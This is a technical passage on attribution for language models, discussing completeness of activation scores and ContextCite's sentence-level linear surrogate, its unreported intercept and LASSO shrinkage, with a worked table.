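One could argue that completeness is the wrong requirement for internal activations, and that the network's slope near an arbitrary baseline is irrelevant to its behaviour on real text. Replacing one activation at a time avoids such slopes, and the resulting scores need not add up to a particular total. But these scores are hard to read as shares, because they miss units that can substitute for each other and double-count units that only work together. A ranking may be enough for choosing circuit nodes, and the ablation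 test can check it. A statement such as "this feature supplies 40 per cent of the score" also requires a meaningful total.

### A surrogate over sentences

Attribution for language models can also stay outside the network. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which parts of a document led a model to give a certain answer. Their method removes random sets of sentences from the document, measures how probable the original answer still is, and fits a linear surrogate:

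log-odds of the answer = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each sentence has a switch zᵢ, as in LIME. The intercept b estimates the log-odds that the model would give the same answer with every sentence removed, when it has only the question and what it learned in training.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the intercept but return only the weights. The intercept affects neither of their quality scores, because one is a rank correlation between summed weights and actual probabilities and the other uses only drops in log-probability. Discarding it is harmless for some uses, such as finding a malicious instruction hidden in a document. In tests of this, the method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

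As in image LIME, the intercept is an extrapolation, because an empty document almost never occurs among the samples. The fit also uses LASSO, a penalty that sets small weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adapts the method to single tokens, uses a penalty strength of 0.01. With many samples and independent effects, this gives zero weight to any sentence that adds less than 0.04 to the log-odds. If 50 sentences add 0.03 each, all of them get zero weight, and the intercept includes 0.75, half of their total effect.

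Without an intercept, a user can't tell how much an answer depends on the document. Suppose one sentence has a weight of 2 for each of two answers and all other weights are zero:

| Intercept | Probability with the document | Probability without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98% | 88% |
| −2 | 50% | 12% |

The two answers have identical attributions, but without the document the model would probably give the first and would rarely give the second. Running the model once with an empty document measures the values in the last column directly.
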